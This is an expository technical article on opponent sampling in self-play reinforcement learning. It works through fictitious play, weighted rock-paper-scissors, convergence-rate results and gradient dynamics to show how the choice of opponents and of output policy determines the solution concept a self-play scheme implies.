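# Opponent sampling in self-play and the solution concept it implies

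## Games, solution concepts and the parts of a self-play scheme

Self-play trains an agent to play a game by having it play against itself. The opponent may be an exact copy of the agent, a saved version from earlier in training, or another agent learning alongside it. Self-play is a reinforcement learning method, in which an agent acts, receives rewards and adjusts its policy. The policy is the rule, today usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to what it does. In 1959, Arthur Samuel described a checkers program that learned through self-play, and in the 1990s Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon used it to reach expert level at backgammon. Later systems used self-play to surpass human experts at Go, chess, poker and some video games (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

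Every such system needs a rule for choosing opponents. The rule affects more than the speed of learning, because a policy's quality depends on the opponents it faces.

The standard model of a single-agent task is the Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, fixed probabilities for what follows each action, and rewards. Every policy then has one expected total reward, and the best policy is the one with the highest. When a second agent is added, a policy's expected reward also depends on how that agent behaves. A chess opening full of traps may win quickly against beginners and lose against masters, and the rules of chess don't determine which result should count. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, 2020) starts from this contrast, and the *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) remarks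 that "optimal" self-play does not appear to be well defined. Defining it requires a solution concept, which is a rule stating which strategies count as solutions of a game.

The difficulty disappears when the opponent is frozen, because a frozen opponent behaves like any other part of the environment. As Hernandez and colleagues point out, each combination of frozen opponents gives the learner a separate Markov decision process with its own best policy. Self-play therefore combines ordinary learning with an outer procedure that repeatedly chooses which of these processes the learner faces.

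### Terms from game theory

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. The function u(a, b) gives the average payoff to a player using policy a against an opponent using policy b. The game is symmetric if both players choose from the same policies and the payoff depends only on the policies, not on which player uses them. In that case u(a, b) = −u(b, a), and any policy has an average payoff of zero against a copy of itself. Game theorists usually write "strategy" where machine learning researchers write "policy", and the difference rarely matters. A pure strategy specifies one choice in every situation. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, such as Rock half the time and Paper the other half.

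A best response to b is a policy a that maximizes u(a, b). A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, each of which is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing only their own. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers two-player zero-sum games with finitely many pure strategies. It shows that each such game has a value v: one player has a mixed strategy that guarantees an average payoff of at least v, and the other has one that holds the first player's average payoff to at most v. In symmetric games, v is zero. A maximin policy is one whose worst payoff over the possible opponents is highest. When players may mix freely, the maximin strategies of a two-player zero-sum game are exactly its equilibrium strategies. The two can differ if mixing is restricted or if the "possible opponents" are only a short list.

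Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of the guarantee, as the amount a best-responding opponent gains against it relative to the value of the game. An equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability. If a policy in a symmetric game has exploitability ε, two copies of it form an ε-Nash equilibrium, which Zhang and colleagues define as a set of strategies in which no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy.

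Maximum expected utility also requires a fixed distribution q over opponents. It picks a policy a that maximizes the average payoff, Σ q(b) · u(a, b). Such a policy is a best response to the mixture q, and a different q may lead to a different policy.

A game is transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. The policies can then be ranked from weakest to strongest. In a non-transitive game, some policies form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats or draws with A, so no ranking describes the results. Even in a transitive game, the equilibrium policy can differ from the policy with the best average score, because averages depend on the size of each win. Suppose A beats B by 1 and C by 1, while B beats C by 10. A beats everyone, and both players choosing A is the only equilibrium. Yet against an opponent drawn evenly from the three, A averages 2/3 of a point and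 B averages 3. If the payoff recorded only wins and losses, A would be the equilibrium choice and also have the best average.

### Weighted rock-paper-scissors

Ordinary rock-paper-scissors is so symmetrical that several solution concepts give nearly the same answer. Unequal stakes make their answers differ. In the version used here, Rock beating Scissors is worth 2 points, and the other two wins (Paper over Rock, Scissors over Paper) are worth 1. The table lists what five policies earn per round.

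| Policy | Against Rock | Against Paper | Against Scissors | Average over the three | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Rock | 0 | −1 | 2 | 1/3 | −1 |
| Always Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Always Scissors | −2 | 1 | 0 | −1/3 | −2 |
| Each with probability 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | −1/3 |
| Rock 1/4, Paper 1/2, Scissors 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Always playing Rock maximizes expected utility against an opponent who picks evenly among the three moves, with an average gain of (0 − 1 + 2)/3 = 1/3. An opponent who knows this strategy plays Paper and wins a point every round, so its exploitability is 1.

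To find the equilibrium, let a player choose Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities r, p and s. The opponent then earns 2s − p by playing Rock, r − s by playing Paper and p − 2r by playing Scissors. The game has value zero, so at equilibrium none of these payoffs can be positive. That requires 2s ≤ p ≤ 2r ≤ 2s, so r = s and p = 2r. The unique equilibrium mixture is therefore Rock 1/4, Paper 1/2, Scissors 1/4. Although a win with Rock pays the most, Paper has the highest probability because it must be played often enough to make Rock unprofitable for the opponent.

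If players cannot mix strategies, maximin ranks Rock and Paper equally, since each loses at most 1, and rejects Scissors. Weighted rock-paper-scissors has no pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, because for any pair of choices at least one player would gain by switching. Some work, such as *Concentration Tail-Bound Analysis of Coevolutionary and Bandit Learning Algorithms* (2024), takes the pure-strategy equilibrium as its target, but a search for one in this game would fail.

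A more permissive concept keeps every undominated strategy. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. Each of the three pure strategies here is the best choice against some opponent, so all three survive. A presentation slide on coevolution, *Solution as Set of Maximal Candidates*, gives the same answer for the ordinary game. The concept is safe because it discards nothing useful, but in a game like this it doesn't rule out any strategies.

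### Solution concepts in coevolution

Coevolutionary computation was the first field to treat this choice as a design decision. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, scores them and breeds new ones from the best. In a coevolutionary algorithm, the scores come from contests with other evolving candidates. The handbook chapter *Coevolutionary Principles* (Popovici, Bucci, Wiegand and de Jong, 2012) describes these algorithms as suited to problems for which no function for evaluating a candidate is present or known. Without such a function, it is hard to judge whether a run is making progress, so the chapter covers both what an algorithm is meant to find (the ends) and how it finds it (the means). Sevan Ficici's 2004 doctoral thesis at Brandeis University, *Solution Concepts in Coevolutionary Algorithms*, had already examined the ends.

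Yo and de Jong (2019), in *A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution*, recommend choosing the solution concept first and then building the algorithm. The Encyclopedia of Machine Learning's entry *Solution Concept* (2010) distinguishes the concept a designer intends from the one the algorithm implements, which is the set of individuals to which the algorithm can converge. The two may differ, and this distinction applies directly to self-play training.

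The same structure also appears well outside games. Popovici (2017), in *Bridging Supervised Learning and Test-Based Co-optimization*, uses the example of placing a limited number of automatic valves in a network of water pipes so that the network survives damage. Each placement is a potential solution and each pattern of damage is a test. One engineer might want the placement with the best average resilience over all damage patterns, while another might want the one with the best worst case. Their answers can differ even though they use the same pipes, valves and simulator. In self-play, the policies are the potential solutions and the opponents are the tests.

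The choice of solution concept also affects whether learning accumulates. Ficici (2005), in *Monotonic solution concepts in coevolution*, considered an algorithm that stores everything it discovers and periodically reports the best solution so far. Ficici showed that whether the reports steadily improve depends on the solution concept, and that the concept implemented by the conventional coevolutionary algorithm does not guarantee steady improvement. Researchers have built archives, procedures for deciding which discoveries to keep, that do guarantee it for a stated concept. Yo and de Jong list Nash Memory for the Nash equilibrium, IPCA for the undominated set and MaxSolve for maximum expected utility. The guarantees hold only if new candidates are sufficiently diverse, and they put no bound on how long improvement takes.

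The literature is divided on which solution concept to prefer. In *On Scalability, Generalization, and Hybridization of Coevolutionary Learning*, a study of the board game Othello, Szubert, Jaśkowski and Krawiec (2013) call maximum expected utility against a randomly selected opponent the most intuitive choice, because it matches the usual machine-learning idea of generalising to unseen cases. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) also favours expected utility, because equilibrium strategies do not necessarily perform well. In weighted rock-paper-scissors, for example, the equilibrium mixture averages zero points against an opponent who always plays Scissors, while Rock would win 2 points a round. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020) argues that the solution of self-play must first be clarified, and adopts the mixed Nash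 equilibrium as a reasonable goal. Much of the disagreement seems to depend on what the designer knows about future opponents. Expected utility is meaningful when the designer can forecast those opponents reliably, and equilibrium play then gives up points. The forecast fails if opponents can study the agent and adapt, but the equilibrium guarantee still holds.

A training rule may not reveal the intended solution concept, because the opponents that teach an agent best need not be the ones its designer wants it to do well against. Yo and de Jong tested this on the problem of finding a rule by which a row of nine cells settles on whichever of two values most of them started with. With only 512 starting patterns, every candidate's true average score can be computed. For the same number of trials, coevolution with 64 patterns at a time found better candidates than a search that tested every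 candidate on all 512. Of four scoring methods, the best gave patterns extra credit for telling candidates apart in ways that few other patterns could. Weighting patterns unevenly during the search therefore helped find candidates with a better evenly weighted average. The evidence is modest, since each method had only ten runs and the reported significance tests treat successive generations as if they were independent.

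### Pool, sampling rule, curator and output rule

Hernandez and colleagues formally describe self-play in three parts, aiming to cover the existing variants. The opponent pool, which they call the menagerie, always includes the policy in training, and its other members all descend from that policy. The sampling rule is a probability distribution over the pool, used to choose the opponents for the next game. The curator determines after each game whether to add the current policy to the pool and which older members to remove. Both the sampling rule and the curator can depend on the current pool and policy.

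A run starts with a single policy in the pool, typically a neural network with random weights. The sampling rule draws opponents, the agent plays a game against them, and the learning algorithm updates the agent's policy. The curator then revises the pool, and the cycle repeats.

Different choices for these parts yield the familiar methods. If the sampling rule always selects the current policy and the curator discards the rest, the agent trains against its latest copy. It trains against its whole history if the curator keeps every version and the sampling rule draws uniformly from them. A more elaborate sampling rule can tabulate the results between pool members and use a meta-solver to compute a distribution from the table.

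The parts of a self-play scheme interact. If the pool grows by one policy per game and each opponent is drawn uniformly, the agent still meets early policies more often, because they are eligible for more draws. By game N, it has met the e-th policy about ln(N/e) times on average. After 500 games, it has met the fifth policy between four and five times on average, and the 250th less than once. Hernandez and colleagues noticed this bias towards early opponents, which are often nearly random, and proposed a sampling rule that favours recent ones to offset it. Hernandez's later doctoral thesis, *Opponent Awareness at all levels of the Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Stack* (2022), reports experiments in which the sequence of opponents greatly affected the dynamics of learning.

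A fourth part, the output rule, specifies what is kept when training ends. Hernandez and colleagues' scheme always keeps the latest policy. The broader framework of Zhang and colleagues, which gives each policy in a population its own sampling rule, returns the whole population and the table of sampling rules. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) distinguishes self-play algorithms by how they produce the next strategy and by whether the current or the average strategy should converge.

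The output rule can completely change the result, even when the opponents, games and learning stay the same. Suppose a self-play run on weighted rock-paper-scissors saves four policies, which always play Rock, Paper, Paper and Scissors, in that order. If the output is the latest policy, it always plays Scissors, the most exploitable choice in the game, and loses 2 points a round to anyone who plays Rock. Drawing one of the four saved policies at random before each round instead gives Rock 1/4, Paper 1/2 and Scissors 1/4, which is the exact equilibrium.

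### An average over all opponents

Hernandez and colleagues present self-play as an approximation to a definite target. For them the solution for an agent is the policy that maximises its expected reward across the entire set of policies the other agents could adopt. In symbols,

π* = arg max over π of ∫ E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t, γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, E denotes the average over chance events in the game, and the integral runs over all possible opponent policies. This is maximum expected utility with every conceivable opponent included. Nobody can compute it except in toy games, so Hernandez and colleagues assume that some far smaller set of policies can stand in for the whole. Self-play, on their account, builds that set from the bottom up. They note a limit to the idea: where the two sides of a game have different sets of policies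 available, a pool descended from one agent contains only one side's policies and may be no substitute for the other's.

A more basic problem with the target is that an average requires weights, and the equation doesn't specify any. If all policies are weighted equally, the result depends on how they are listed. In weighted rock-paper-scissors, an even average over Rock, Paper and Scissors makes Rock the best policy. If Paper is listed three times under different names, an even average over the five entries has the opponent play Paper with probability 3/5, and the best policy becomes Scissors, with a gain of 1/5, even though the game is the same. Such duplicates are routine with neural networks, because many different parameter settings produce identical play.

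Listing mixed strategies as well does not help. Drawing a mixed strategy uniformly from the set of all possible ones gives an average opponent that plays each move a third of the time, so Rock is best. But one can also describe a mixed strategy by two numbers, the chance of Paper and the chance of Rock when the move is not Paper. If both numbers are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average opponent plays Rock 1/4, Paper 1/2 and Scissors 1/4, and every policy earns zero against it. No uniform probability distribution exists over networks whose weights can take any real value. Popovici's corresponding definition in co-optimization includes the necessary assumption that the average is well defined.

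In a large game, the choice among reasonable weightings of opponents seems to matter. Nearly all conceivable chess policies blunder within a few moves, so most weightings spread widely over them would mainly reward skill at punishing blunders, which is not what designers of chess programs want. Designers could instead weight opponents by purpose, for example by how often the agent will meet each kind of player once it is in use, but that information has to come from outside the game. Without it, the curator and the sampling rule determine the weights in self-play, and the weights change as the pool grows.

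## Fictitious self-play: answering the average of the past

One of the oldest learning procedures in game theory weights opponents by counting every past move equally. In fictitious play, two players meet round after round, and each plays a best response to the average of everything the other has done so far. Brown (1949), in *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions*, introduced it as a way to compute solutions of games, and a 1951 article by Brown gave it its name. If the opponent's moves so far are b₁, …, bₜ, the player's next move is

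aₜ₊₁ = arg max over a of (1/t) · Σ u(a, bᵢ).

In self-play terms, the pool holds every past best response, the sampling rule draws from it uniformly, and the output rule returns the average of those responses.

Brown had the players move in turn, so the second player knew the first player's latest choice. Nearly all later work has them move simultaneously, a change that Berger (2007) traced through the literature in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*. In two-player zero-sum games, the order of moves affects only the speed of convergence. Robinson (1951) proved in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* that, under either order, the payoffs that the two average strategies guarantee approach the value of the game in every such game with finitely many pure strategies. The exploitability of both averages therefore tends to zero.

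Robinson's proof is by induction on the size of the game. It tracks the total payoff that each pure strategy would have earned against the opponent's history, and divides that history into long windows of equal length. If some strategy is never a best response during a window, play in that window is fictitious play in a smaller game without that strategy. The theorem already holds for the smaller game, so the gap between the two players' best totals grows only slightly. If every strategy is a best response at some moment in the window, the totals are close together at its end, because one round changes a total by at most the largest payoff in the game. The gap is then bounded by a constant that depends on the length of the window but not on the length of the history. In both cases, the gap divided by the number of rounds shrinks towards zero.

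### The first rounds of weighted rock-paper-scissors

If both players open with Rock and break ties by the same rule, their histories stay identical because the game is symmetric, so one list of moves describes both. After r Rocks, p Papers and s Scissors, the total payoffs against this history are 2s − p for Rock, r − s for Paper and p − 2r for Scissors. Each player then plays the move with the highest total.

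| Round | Move | Rock, Paper, Scissors so far | Rock's total | Paper's total | Scissors' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| 2 | Paper | 1, 1, 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Paper | 1, 3, 0 | −3 | 1 | 1 |

Paper and Scissors now tie. Suppose a player facing a tie repeats the previous move. A fourth Paper follows, which puts Scissors ahead, and play continues with 4 Scissors, 8 Rocks, 20 Papers, 12 Scissors and 16 Rocks. Each move's runs keep getting longer. After the opening move, the k-th run of Rocks ends at round 16k² + 1, when the history contains (2k + 1)² Rocks, 8k² − 4k Papers and 4k² Scissors. As k grows, these shares approach the equilibrium mixture of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The next table tracks play at the end of five of these runs of Rocks.

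| After round | Share of Rock | Share of Paper | Share of Scissors | Exploitability of the average | Exploitability of the latest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.529 | 0.235 | 0.235 | 0.294 | 1 |
| 65 | 0.385 | 0.369 | 0.246 | 0.138 | 1 |
| 145 | 0.338 | 0.414 | 0.248 | 0.090 | 1 |
| 1,601 | 0.275 | 0.475 | 0.250 | 0.026 | 1 |
| 10,001 | 0.260 | 0.490 | 0.250 | 0.010 | 1 |

### The average and the latest policy

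Robinson's theorem applies to the fifth column of that table but not the sixth. The latest move is always a pure strategy, and every pure strategy in this game has an exploitability of at least 1, so more training cannot bring the latest move's exploitability below 1. Berger notes that the sequence of moves can converge only by becoming constant at a pure equilibrium, which this game lacks.

The problem is worst when the average is closest to equilibrium. If the history matched the equilibrium mixture exactly, every move would earn zero against it, so any policy would be a best response, including always playing Rock. An agent could therefore answer the past perfectly and still have an exploitability of 1. The run above never matches the mixture exactly, but it comes close enough to cause the same difficulty. After 10,001 rounds, Rock would have averaged 0.0100 points against the history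 and Paper 0.0101. A learning algorithm that estimates payoffs from sampled games would struggle to distinguish these values, so chance would largely decide which move the latest policy played.

The same opponents therefore lead to two solution concepts, depending on which policy the designer keeps. The average policy approaches a Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, while the latest policy approximately maximizes expected utility against opponents drawn from the agent's own history.

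The name "fictitious self-play" is now also used for systems that save versions of the agent, draw opponents evenly from them and deploy the newest version. AlphaStar's designers, who built the program to play the video game StarCraft II, describe the method as maximising an average result over past opponents. These systems use the sampling rule of fictitious play but don't output the average policy, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to them. Their newest policy may still be strong. Chess and Go have deterministic equilibrium strategies, so a single policy could in principle be unexploitable there, but Robinson's theorem provides no evidence that the newest policy is.

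A designer who wants to play the average can keep all the saved policies and draw one at the start of each game. That policy must play the whole game, because switching between moves would produce combinations of moves that no saved policy played. Alternatively, the designer can train another network to reproduce the average.

### Learning both policies

Rock-paper-scissors has three pure strategies. In poker, a pure strategy fixes an action for every combination of cards and bets that a player might see, so the number of pure strategies grows exponentially with the size of the game. Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015), in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, showed how to run fictitious play in games with many moves without listing every pure strategy.

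Averaging two policies takes some care in these games. Suppose one past policy always bets at the start and always calls if the opponent raises, while another bets one time in ten and always folds to a raise. An even mixture picks one of them before the game and sticks to it. A player who has bet and now faces a raise is ten times as likely to be using the first policy as the second, so a single policy that behaves like the mixture must call with probability 10/11. Taking the plain average of the two responses would give 1/2. The formula of Heinrich and colleagues makes this correction in general:

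σ(s, a) ∝ λ₁x₁(s)π₁(s, a) + λ₂x₂(s)π₂(s, a).

Here σ(s, a) is the probability that the averaged policy takes action a in situation s, πᵢ(s, a) is the same probability for policy i, λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights of the two policies in the mixture, and xᵢ(s) is the probability that policy i's own earlier choices lead to s. With this averaging, their first algorithm, XFP, keeps the guarantee of ordinary fictitious play, but it has to work through every situation in the game at each iteration. Their second, fictitious self-play, learns from sampled games instead. It uses reinforcement learning to find an approximate best response and supervised learning, which fits a model to recorded examples, to produce the average.

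Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, used a neural network for each of the two parts and called the result neural fictitious self-play. The first network estimates the value of each action from a memory of recent games, and choosing the action with the highest value gives the approximate best response. The second learns to imitate the first network's actions throughout training. Its memory uses reservoir sampling, which keeps a fixed number of examples and gives old and new ones the same chance of being kept.

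If the agents always played their average policies during training, each would face the right opponent but produce no new best-response behaviour for its second network to imitate. Heinrich and Silver therefore had each agent play its best response in a tenth of the games and its average policy in the rest.

They tested the method on Leduc Hold'em, a small poker game with six cards and two rounds of betting. It reached an exploitability of 0.06, which XFP typically reached after about 1,000 passes through the full game. Exploitability here is the average payoff of the best responses to a pair of policies, so the figure is not on the same scale as those for rock-paper-scissors above. The method diverged when they replaced the reservoir with a window of recent behaviour. Raising the share of best-response games from a tenth to a half stalled progress.

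A comparison in the same game separated the effect of averaging the output from the effect of the choice of opponents. Heinrich and Silver trained agents with DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning method, using only games between their latest policies. A second network recorded each agent's average behaviour without influencing play. The latest policy was highly exploitable, as expected of a deterministic poker player. The average did not approach an equilibrium either, so in this experiment averaging at the end was not enough when the agents had never played against averages. Heinrich and Silver attribute this to the training data, since games between latest policies covered a narrow and quickly shifting set of situations.

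The agent also played a game of realistic size, Limit Texas Hold'em, where measuring a policy's exploitability takes far more computation. Against the three best programs of the 2014 Annual Computer Poker Competition, it lost by 52.1, 17.4 and 13.6 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand, with margins of error of about 9. These were narrow defeats, since a player who always folds loses 750. The results are now of historical interest, but in 2016 they were notable for a program that had started without poker knowledge.

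The policy in those matches always took the action to which the average network gave the highest probability, so it was neither the latest policy nor strictly the average one. During training, it lost about 20 thousandths per hand to one of the three programs, compared with about 50 for the average policy itself. However, a policy can do better against a particular opponent and still have a worse guarantee. Rounding the equilibrium of weighted rock-paper-scissors in the same way would produce an agent that always plays Paper, with an exploitability of 1.

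### Shapley's cycle and the choice among equilibria

Robinson's theorem applies only to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (Shapley, 1963 RAND memorandum; published as a book chapter in 1964) showed how fictitious play can fail in other games. In its example, each player picks 1, 2 or 3. The first player scores a point if the numbers match. The second scores a point if its number is one below the first player's, with 3 counting as one below 1. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each number with probability 1/3.

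If both players start with 1, the second eventually switches to 3 and the first follows. The second then switches to 2, the first follows again, and they keep cycling through the three choices forever. Each run of unchanged choices lasts about 1.47 times as long as the one before it, so a full cycle of six runs takes about ten times as long as the previous cycle. The most recent runs always make up a large part of the history, so the averages keep circling the equilibrium without approaching it.

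The runs in weighted rock-paper-scissors also lengthen, but much more slowly. The run of Rocks that ends at round 10,001 is 200 moves long, or 2% of the history, and later runs make up a smaller and smaller share. That is why the average settles in this game but not in Shapley's. Fictitious play also converges in some games that are not zero-sum, such as potential games, in which a single function gives every player's gain from switching. But Shapley's example shows that convergence is not guaranteed in general, and Shapley notes that games with more players can behave in the same way.

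When a zero-sum game has several equilibria, the theorem guarantees only that the averages approach the set of equilibria. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, proved that in some games they never settle on a single equilibrium, however the players break ties. In one of Moon's examples, the first player has two actions and the second player has three. The first player's two actions earn 1 and 0 respectively against the second player's first action, 0 and 1 against its second, and 1/4 each against its third. The value of the game is 1/4, and the first player can guarantee it by choosing the first action with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4.

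All these strategies have zero exploitability, but they are not equally good against an opponent who makes mistakes. If the second player wrongly keeps to its first action, the first player earns from 1/4 to 3/4 a round, depending on which equilibrium strategy it uses. Fictitious play guarantees the minimum but does not determine how well the agent punishes errors.

### How slowly the average converges

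A guarantee of convergence in the limit is of little use if training stops long before play gets close to that limit. For a game with m strategies for one player and n for the other, Robinson's argument gives a bound on exploitability that shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/(m+n−2)) after t rounds. If each player has ten strategies, halving the bound takes 2¹⁸ (about 262,000) times as many rounds.

In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the true rate is always at least as fast as t^(−1/2), which would mean that halving the error takes at most four times as many rounds. The conjecture is now known to be false, but it survived for decades, partly because numerical experiments tended to agree with it.

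The first refutation, *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014), relied on ties. It studied a game in which two players each name one of n options and the first player scores a point if they match. If an adversary may break every tie in the most harmful way, the convergence rate drops to t^(−1/n). Ties also matter in weighted rock-paper-scissors. If players repeat their previous move at a tie, as in the rule used above, the average's exploitability after t rounds is roughly 1/√t. If they switch at every tie, play falls into a repeating pattern of eight moves, and exploitability is exactly 1/t.

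This left open a weaker form of the conjecture, which assumes either a fixed tie-breaking rule or no ties. It holds for some families of games. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) proves the t^(−1/2) rate for weighted versions of rock-paper-scissors, including the one used here, provided both players start alike. The proof holds however ties are broken.

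*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) showed that the weaker form fails in general. It gives a game with ten actions per player and no ties after the first round, in which fictitious play converges at a rate of t^(−1/3). The game links three copies of rock-paper-scissors so that a long stretch of play in one copy undoes the progress made in another, and play returning to a copy almost starts over.

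In November 2026, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono extended the result in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they constructed a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the rate is t^(−1/k), again without ties after the opening. So no single negative power of t bounds the error in all zero-sum games. In their game with 76 actions per player (k = 8), halving the error takes about 256 times as many rounds. They checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean. It remains open how slow the rate can become for a given number of actions when ties follow a fixed rule, and which properties of a game ensure Karlin's rate.

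These games were specially built, so they don't show that poker or StarCraft behaves as badly. But even the favourable rate is slow when each "round" means training a neural network. In weighted rock-paper-scissors, the average still has an exploitability of about 0.10 after 101 exact best responses, and a network's best responses are only approximate.

### Anticipating the next response, and learning from records

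Much of the delay comes from overshooting. Fictitious play keeps repeating a move until the history makes another one better, and by then the average has moved too far. In *Anticipatory Fictitious Play*, Cloud, Wang and Kerr (2023) proposed that each player first predict the opponent's next best response, add it provisionally to the opponent's history, and answer the adjusted average. Only this answer enters the permanent history.

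The change greatly reduces exploitability in weighted rock-paper-scissors with the tie rule that repeats the previous move. After one Rock and three Papers, ordinary fictitious play chooses Paper again. One more Paper would make Scissors the best response, so the anticipating player switches to Scissors immediately. Play then follows the eight-move pattern, and exploitability is 1/t, compared with about 1/√t for ordinary fictitious play. Each round of the new method requires two best responses, so a fair comparison gives it half as many rounds, but its exploitability is still much lower.

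Cloud and colleagues made that adjustment in tests on 1,000 random games with 30 actions per player. Their method was better in about half the games after about six best responses, and in nearly all of them by 130. They proved the 1/t rate for ordinary rock-paper-scissors and a related four-action game. For zero-sum games in general, they proved only the same weak bound as Robinson's.

Offline variants learn without playing new games. *Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) starts from a fixed set of recorded games and weights the records to imitate a different opponent. If the recorded opponent plays Rock 60% of the time and the desired one plays it a third of the time, each record in which the opponent plays Rock counts 5/9 as much as before. The algorithm learns a best response from the reweighted records, updates the average policy, and then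 changes the weights again.

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors with records of that kind, a policy that copies the recorded play loses to Paper, and a policy that maximises payoff against the recorded opponent always plays Paper. Chen and colleagues' method approaches the equilibrium because the opponent it responds to keeps changing, even though the data are fixed.

Reweighting cannot supply games that nobody recorded. Chen and colleagues added a duplicate of Rock that appears in the records only when it beats Scissors, so it seems to win every time. A learner that estimates the duplicate's value from those records alone adopts it and becomes highly exploitable. They reduced the problem with a learning method that lowers the estimated value of rarely seen actions. With such gaps in the data, though, the exact equilibrium cannot be found, and the aim becomes the lowest exploitability achievable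 from the records.

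## Self-play against the latest copy

The simplest sampling rule puts all the probability on the newest policy, whereas fictitious self-play gives every past policy the same weight. Hernandez and colleagues call this rule naive self-play and trace it back to Samuel's checkers program, while Zhang and colleagues call it vanilla self-play. The opponent can be an exact copy that changes with every update, or a frozen copy of the previous version that the agent trains against until it has found a good response. Either way, training doesn't reward the agent for still being able to beat policies it no longer faces.

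### A score that stays at zero

In a symmetric zero-sum game, an agent of any skill level averages zero against a copy of itself, so the training score can't show progress. Designers have to measure progress with games against saved versions of the agent or outside opponents.

The agent can still learn because the algorithm varies only one side of the game. Let θ be the parameters of the agent's policy, such as network weights, and φ those of its opponent. The algorithm sets φ equal to θ, estimates how the payoff u(θ, φ) changes as θ varies and φ stays fixed, and moves θ in the direction that raises the payoff. If it varied both together, the two effects would cancel, because u(θ, θ) is zero for every θ. The opponent also changes after each step, and in general no single quantity rises from one step to the next.

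If training settles on a policy, and no other policy would do better against it than it does against itself, then it is a best response to itself. Two copies of it therefore form a Nash equilibrium, and its exploitability is zero. Training can thus reach the same solution that the average policy in fictitious play approaches, without any averaging. But gradient methods may never settle, and if they do, it may be on a policy that a very different one would beat, because they test only small changes.

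### The cycle and its average

Exact best responses in weighted rock-paper-scissors never converge. Paper is the best response to Rock, Scissors to Paper, and Rock to Scissors, so the policies cycle. The exploitability of the latest policy repeats the sequence 1, 1, 2 for as long as training lasts.

Averaging the policies does not fix this. The cycle visits each move equally often, so its time average plays each with probability 1/3, which loses 1/3 of a point per round to Rock. The equilibrium is Rock 1/4, Paper 1/2, Scissors 1/4. The best response to a single move is the move that beats it, however much the win is worth, so changing the stakes does not change the cycle. If Rock's win were worth 10 points instead of 2, the equilibrium would shift to Rock 1/12, Paper 5/6, Scissors 1/12, but the cycle's average would still be uniform, and its exploitability would rise from 1/3 to 3. The uniform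 average is the equilibrium in ordinary rock-paper-scissors only because all three wins are worth the same.

Other learners do reach equilibrium on average while facing nothing but their latest copy. What matters is their regret, the difference between what the best fixed strategy would have earned against the same sequence of opponents and what the learner actually earned. Suppose two exact copies play policies x₁, …, x_T over T rounds. Their expected payoff is zero in every round, so the average regret is simply

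max over a of (1/T) · Σ u(a, xₜ) = max over a of u(a, x̄),

where x̄ is the average policy. The right-hand side is the exploitability of x̄. In exact-copy self-play, average regret and the exploitability of the average policy are therefore the same number. For the cycle of best responses it stays at 1/3, since always playing Rock would have earned that much. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret tends to zero against any sequence of opponents, and its average policy must approach equilibrium. Such learners typically adjust their probabilities gradually, in steps that shrink over time, instead of jumping to the best response.

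Whether averaging fixes self-play against the latest copy therefore depends on the learning algorithm. Averaging isn't guaranteed to work with DQN, which is consistent with DQN's failure in Heinrich and Silver's poker experiment.

### Gradient steps spiral outwards

Small steps prevent the jumps from one move to another, but the latest policy still doesn't settle. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where every win is worth 1, gives a clean calculation. Let d be the difference between the current policy and the uniform mixture, with components d_R, d_P and d_S that sum to zero. Against the current policy, the three moves earn

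g = (d_S − d_P, d_R − d_S, d_P − d_R).

A gradient step of size 0.1 adds 0.1 · g to the policy. Multiplying d and g component by component and summing gives zero, so the step is at right angles to the line from the uniform mixture to the current policy. Because the components of d sum to zero, the squared length of g is exactly three times that of d. By Pythagoras's theorem, the new squared distance from the uniform mixture is

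|d|² + 0.1² · 3|d|² = 1.03 · |d|².

Every step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1.03. A run that starts with Rock at 34% and the other two moves at 33% circles the equilibrium about once every 37 steps, and its distance grows by about 72% with each loop. After 250 steps, the agent plays Rock 45% of the time, Paper 7% and Scissors 48%. Its exploitability has risen from 0.01 to 0.42, even though every step improved its play against the current opponent. Fewer than 30 steps later, one of the probabilities reaches zero.

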